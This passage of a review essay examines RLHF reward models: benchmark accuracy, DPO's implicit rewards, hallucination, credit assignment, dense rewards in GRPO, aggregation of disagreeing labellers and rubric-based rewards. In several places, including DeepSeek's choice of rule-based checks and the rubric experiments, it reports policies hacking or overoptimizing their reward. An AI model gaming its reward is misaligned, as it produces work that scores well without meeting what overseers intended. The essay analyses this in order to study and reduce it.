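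Razin and colleagues add that when training runs longer, an inaccurate reward model makes true quality level off sooner and perhaps then fall. They also tried a public reward model with high variance and poor accuracy, and it produced the largest rise in its own score without a matching rise in true reward. Variance therefore matters most when training is short, as it usually is, and accuracy matters more as training continues.

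### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. To check whether the benchmark score predicts performance elsewhere, they had a language model write 16 answers to each question in several standard tests, and used each of 113 reward models to select the answer with the highest reward. Across the reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on those tests.

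The results differed when Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning, running PPO with 17 reward models. Policies trained with reward models that scored very low on the benchmark were weak, but those trained with reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 were about equally good. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had been built from different starting models, even if the reward model was near the top of the benchmark. It also dropped when the two had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

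Accuracy should matter more in best-of-16 selection, which uses only the order of the scores, than in PPO, which also uses the distances between them and changes the answers the reward model must judge. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train one on their own base model. This evidence still supports improving the reward model, but a developer who already has a decent one may gain more by matching it to the policy than by raising its accuracy.

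### Is reinforcement learning needed at all?

Chaudhari and colleagues see two advantages in reinforcement learning over imitation. The model can try out new answers, and it can learn from bad ones. A method can have one of these advantages without the other. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from rejected answers but samples no new ones during training.

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

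R(c, o) = β · log[π(o | c) / π_start(o | c)] + β · log Z(c).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when two answers are compared. Developers can put the remaining difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the comparisons directly, so that it serves as its own "implicit" reward model. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in reward is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first answer is then about 53%.

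In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, the starting model, which had learned by imitation, averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A DPO version averaged 60.3, and the best PPO version, using reward models trained on the same preference data, did slightly better. DPO doesn't try out new answers during training, so most of the gain came without exploration. Both later models had data that the starting model lacked, so this is only a rough test of imitation, but it suggests that learning from preference comparisons mattered more than exploration.

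Exploration also depends on how likely the model is to give a good answer when training starts. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, even the favourable upper bound on training time is inversely proportional to that probability.

Chaudhari and colleagues also suspect that DPO may not extend to unfamiliar prompts without an explicit reward model. Early evidence seemed to support this. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that implicit reward models consistently did worse than explicit ones at 2 to 7 billion parameters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models on the same data, then tested how well they ranked new answers. The explicit models did better when the answers had been paraphrased or translated, but the implicit models did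 as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data.

An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit one adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so raising its reward for one answer may not affect the reward for a paraphrase, or may even lower it. Razin and colleagues also showed that implicit models can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, so having to learn both doesn't explain why they struggle. In a puzzle about finding a route through a graph, their implicit model recognized correct routes 99% of the time but couldn't produce a single one.

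So the evidence gives more reason to worry about DPO with unfamiliar wording than with unfamiliar subjects. But these tests measure how well the model ranks answers, while Chaudhari and colleagues were concerned with what it writes. Dropping the separate reward model also doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also describes DPO-type methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

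### Hallucination

Chaudhari and colleagues call the reward model's misgeneralization a primary cause of hallucination and cite Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That paper doesn't support the claim, because it analyses language models after pre-training, before any reward model is involved. It shows that they will make things up even if their training text contains no errors.

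The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule could predict. If many such facts appear exactly once in the training text, many other true ones probably don't appear at all. A "calibrated" model, whose probabilities match how often statements really occur, has to leave some probability for these unseen facts. It can't tell them from the far more numerous falsehoods that look just like them, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, under some regularity conditions, the rate of hallucination is at least

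(share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − (small terms).

If half of the lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. Kalai and Vempala add that later training, including RLHF, has tended to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that answer prompts and again finds that error-free training text would not prevent errors.

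A poor reward model can still worsen hallucination by rewarding confident false answers. On the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, the reward model with the best overall score chose the accurate answer from four options 85% of the time, so training could still reinforce some mistakes. Chaudhari and colleagues do not measure how many hallucinations arise this way, and the paper they cite traces hallucination to an earlier stage of training.

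## Can one score for a whole answer carry what people want?

Even a reward model that ranked every answer correctly would give each answer a single score, and that score would be the same for every reader. Chaudhari and colleagues count both facts as weaknesses. Because the score comes only after the whole answer, the training algorithm has to determine how much each word contributed to it. And a score fitted to many people's choices may not match what any one of them wants.

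### Three kinds of sparse feedback

Human feedback can be "sparse" in three senses. Developers may have few labels compared with all the text a model could write, which is the coverage problem. Each label may carry little information, since a choice between two answers gives at most one bit and no reason. Or the reward may come only once, at the end of an answer. Ten times as many comparisons would improve coverage, but each would still come without a reason and still apply to a whole answer.

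How much the missing reasons matter depends on what developers want to learn. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analysed a dataset in which labellers had given choices, scores and written comments. The choices supplied most of the information needed to recover the labellers' overall preference, and the scores and comments added only a little, partly because the target was itself a preference. The comments were more useful for explaining why labellers disagreed. The survey also argues that finding the faulty step in a chain of reasoning requires richer feedback than a choice.

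### Which words earned the score

If a 200-token answer is right except for one number and the reward model gives it a below-average score, the simplest training algorithm lowers the probability of all 200 tokens, including the 199 good ones. Over many answers this evens out, because the good tokens also appear in answers that score well. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes this difficulty, known as credit assignment, as a widely acknowledged problem in RLHF.

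As a toy example, suppose each of the 200 tokens is an independent choice worth +1 or −1, and the reward is their sum. We can estimate the effect of one choice by multiplying it by the reward and averaging over many answers. The true effect is 1, but the other 199 choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 14. It takes about 800 answers to reduce the error to half the size of the effect, whereas one answer would be enough if every token had its own score.

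PPO's critic is meant to reduce this noise. If its estimate of the final reward drops after a token, that token gets more of the blame. But the critic learns its estimates from the same end-of-answer scores.

Chaudhari and colleagues review several ways to give more detailed feedback. Labellers can score segments of an answer, or even individual tokens, and written comments can identify what went wrong. Developers can train separate reward models for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, or add rewards for intermediate stages of an answer. Chaudhari and colleagues expect denser rewards to speed up training and perhaps improve generalization, but acknowledge that people rarely judge half a sentence.

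"RLHF Deciphered" cites conflicting early results on step-by-step feedback. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that it brought no major improvement in final performance, but in 2023 Lightman and colleagues found it significantly more useful. The later experiments used larger models, more feedback and a harder task, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changes mattered.

### Treating the answer as one action

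*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF doesn't need to model partial answers. Only the complete answer gets a real reward, so the paper treats the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods make the same simplification.

One algorithm that Ahmadian and colleagues recommend needs no critic. It samples several answers to a prompt and weights each one by its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first gets a weight of 3 − 1 = 2, and each of the others gets 1 − 5/3, or about −0.67.

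They also varied a PPO setting that controls how much training relies on the critic's estimates for unfinished answers, and reward was higher when training relied on them less. A basic policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets.

Their explanation is that a fine-tuned language model has few real choices to make, because at most points it gives nearly all the probability to a handful of tokens. In the toy calculation, if the model had a real choice at only 10 of the 200 tokens, the number of answers needed would fall from about 800 to 36.

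These experiments compare ways of using an end-of-answer score. They show that a critic's estimates for partial answers added little. But a person who pointed out the wrong number would supply information that was not available to the critic.

### What DeepSeek found

Rewarding only the end of an answer has worked especially well for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that wrote 16 answers to each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that later doubled. Simple rules checked the final result and the format, but not the steps in between. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

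This works only if some answers succeed. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct one. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, the chance is 1.6%, and when every answer in a group is wrong, the algorithm has nothing to compare. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls this an exploration bottleneck and proposes denser rewards to get around it.

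DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored final answers or steps, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of resources. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models early on and dropped them. Its developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct.

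Chaudhari and colleagues list reward hacking as a possible consequence of sparse rewards. DeepSeek's success with end-of-answer scores suggests otherwise, but those scores came from a rule that checks answers rather than a network that can make mistakes. In ordinary RLHF, such a network produces the end-of-answer score, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that scoring only at the end is safe there.

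### Recent tests of denser rewards

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,668 training runs on small models, mostly on mathematics problems. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, gives every token in an answer the same credit. To score parts of a solution, Singh and colleagues cut it at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. If one of the four attempts succeeded from the cut before a segment and three succeeded from the cut after it, the segment earned a credit of 0.5.

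After equal numbers of updates, this dense reward led the end-only reward by 1.5 percentage points on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the extra attempts accounted for 91% of all the text the model generated. With the same number of generated tokens, end-only training made 584 updates and dense training 50, and the dense reward finished 14.3 points behind. Singh and colleagues then repeated the comparison with twelve new random seeds and fewer attempts per cut:

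| Attempts per cut | Difference from end-only reward, equal tokens | Difference, equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

A learned critic needs no extra attempts. Its better version finished 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens, but it increased training time by almost a quarter and was 0.7 points behind at equal time.

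These solutions were only a few hundred tokens long, and all the step scores came from checking final answers, so the scores contained no new human judgement. The results are evidence against generating more text to get dense rewards, but they don't show how much a good set of human step labels would help.

Denser feedback may work better for long tasks. *FLARE* (2026) trained coding agents, which may take dozens of steps to fix a fault in a software project. A separate model with 4 billion parameters classified each step by how likely it was to ruin the attempt, and the agent's rewards were based partly on these classifications. Across four benchmarks, scores were on average 9.19% higher, in relative terms, with step rewards than with a pass-or-fail reward. Given the results of Singh and colleagues, it would be useful to know how large the gain is when both methods use the same amount of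 computing.

Some researchers use "dense" to mean partial credit for a finished answer. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained a model to select the database columns needed to answer a question. Rewarding only exactly correct selections improved column selection by 2.7 points, whereas partial credit improved it by 0.8 and made the full system 1.5 points worse than before training. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained models to restore the order of a document. All-or-nothing rewards did about as well as partial credit on one model and much worse on another. Reward models in RLHF already give graded scores, so these results matter mainly for tasks with exact checks.

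### Averaging over people who disagree

A reward model learns from many labellers. Chaudhari and colleagues object that the resulting scores are "inconsistent with any single human's preferences". They call this misspecification, because a single score can't represent a spread of opinions.

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted difference in reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The KL-penalized policy then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.41/β). If the two answers start out equally likely, the policy picks A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. With the lighter penalty, the 40% of labellers who prefer B get it only 2% of the time.

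The same votes could come from labellers who all feel the same way, each only 60% sure that A is better. The reward model would learn the same difference of 0.41, but a policy that nearly always wrote A would not disappoint anyone very much. Developers can tell the two situations apart only if they ask the same people more than once or track how each person votes on related questions. The votes also don't show how much people care, so a joke that mildly amuses 60% of readers gets the same score whether it deeply offends the rest or merely bores them.

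In this example, the single score predicts the vote correctly but doesn't represent the two camps. A single score per answer can fit any split on one pair, but with three answers it may be unable to fit even the votes. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

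No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. To match the votes, the Bradley–Terry model would need a difference of log 2, or 0.69, at each step, but the three differences around the loop must add to zero. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair. More votes would not change this, even though each person ranks the answers consistently.

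### A distribution of rewards

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest giving each answer a distribution of rewards. The spread would reflect differences between people and changes in one person's preferences from one occasion to another.

A separate distribution for each answer still can't capture the cycle. Suppose people give their first choice a 2, their second a 1 and their last a 0. Answer A then gets a 2 from one third of people, a 1 from another third and a 0 from the rest, and so do B and C. The three distributions are identical, so they can't show that most people prefer A to B. To represent that preference, the model has to track which scores belong to the same person.

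Policy training also needs a rule for turning the distribution back into a number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one that guards against reward hacking. If the possible rewards for an answer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the policy should train on

μ − σ²/(2β).

At β = 0.5, an answer with a mean reward of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.95, so it ranks below an answer whose reward is certain to be 1. Hahami and colleagues derive the rule but don't test it in training.

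Their distribution describes the reward model's uncertainty, which developers might estimate by training several reward models and seeing where they differ. More data can reduce this uncertainty but may not reduce disagreement among people. Applying the same penalty to human disagreement would steer the policy away from controversial answers. Some developers may want that, but it would be a decision about whose wishes count, and the mathematics of reward hacking doesn't justify it.

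### Keeping one score, or learning one for each user

There is a practical case for a single score, because the developer has to choose how the model answers a stranger by default, and knowing the distribution of opinions doesn't settle that choice. In her survey *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, Paunova (2025) finds that single-objective methods still dominate practice and suggests that training a single policy may suffice where preferences are fixed. She also finds that multi-objective methods do better when the objectives really conflict.

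A developer who needs one default answer could choose the one that the fewest people strongly dislike instead of relying on pooled votes, which don't contain the information needed to find it. A single scoring function can also serve different people if the context includes what each person wants. Whether reward models can learn to use that information is an empirical question.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test with 2,830 questions, each with a list of what a particular user wanted from the answer. Each question has two answers, one that meets these wishes and one that deliberately ignores them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer fairly high marks for general quality. But on a five-point scale for personal fit, the answers that met the user's wishes averaged above 4.8, and those that ignored them averaged below 1.5.

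The most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Most of the models, including this one, were not given the user's history, so they must have relied on what people generally like. The answers that ignored the user's wishes also scored somewhat lower on general quality, which would have helped the models reject them. Reward models designed for personalization were right 49% to 68% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Ma and colleagues had to adapt these models because the dataset has only one question per user, which is little to learn a person's tastes from.

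The test also doesn't measure whether a model can give two people different scores for the same answer. Each question comes with one user's wishes, so a model that gives each answer a single fixed score could in principle get every question right. Poor results on the test show that personal preferences are hard to predict, but a model could do well without solving the 60–40 problem.

### Rewards from existing knowledge

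Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that they expect developers to rely less on feedback from humans or AI by using "existing knowledge sources to construct rewards". They consider this one of the most promising directions for RLHF.

The forecast has held up well for mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* used known answers and software tests, which require no new judgement of each output. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes such signals as typically low in noise but limited to areas where something outside the model can check correctness.

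Elsewhere, developers have mostly replaced human feedback with feedback from AI. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, the company used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

Rubrics extend automatic scoring to questions without a single correct answer. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubric as a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A medical rubric might give 5 points for the right diagnosis, 4 for recognizing an emergency and 1 for mentioning the usual treatment. An answer that misses only the emergency would get 6 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.6.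 Unlike an ordinary preference score, the rubric shows which criteria the answer missed, but the policy still receives one number for the whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics and a smaller version of it to grade answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and measured how often its answers beat those of a stronger version of the model. Training on their best rubrics, rather than to imitate good answers, raised the win rate from 35.9% to 39.7% on general questions, from 25.8% to 34.4% on health and from 26.0% to 49.6% on finance. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, and may have favoured answers that met its own criteria. But scores also rose on separate tests whose criteria experts had set, from 0.30 to 0.35 in health and from 0.22 to 0.30 in finance.

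A rubric can draw on existing knowledge, such as the correct diagnosis, but in these experiments one AI model chose the criteria and another decided whether each answer met them. Training against rubrics can also lead to overoptimization, as it did in the medical experiments with a weaker judge. So for open-ended tasks, developers now need less human feedback but depend more on AI feedback, whereas the forecast expected both to decline.
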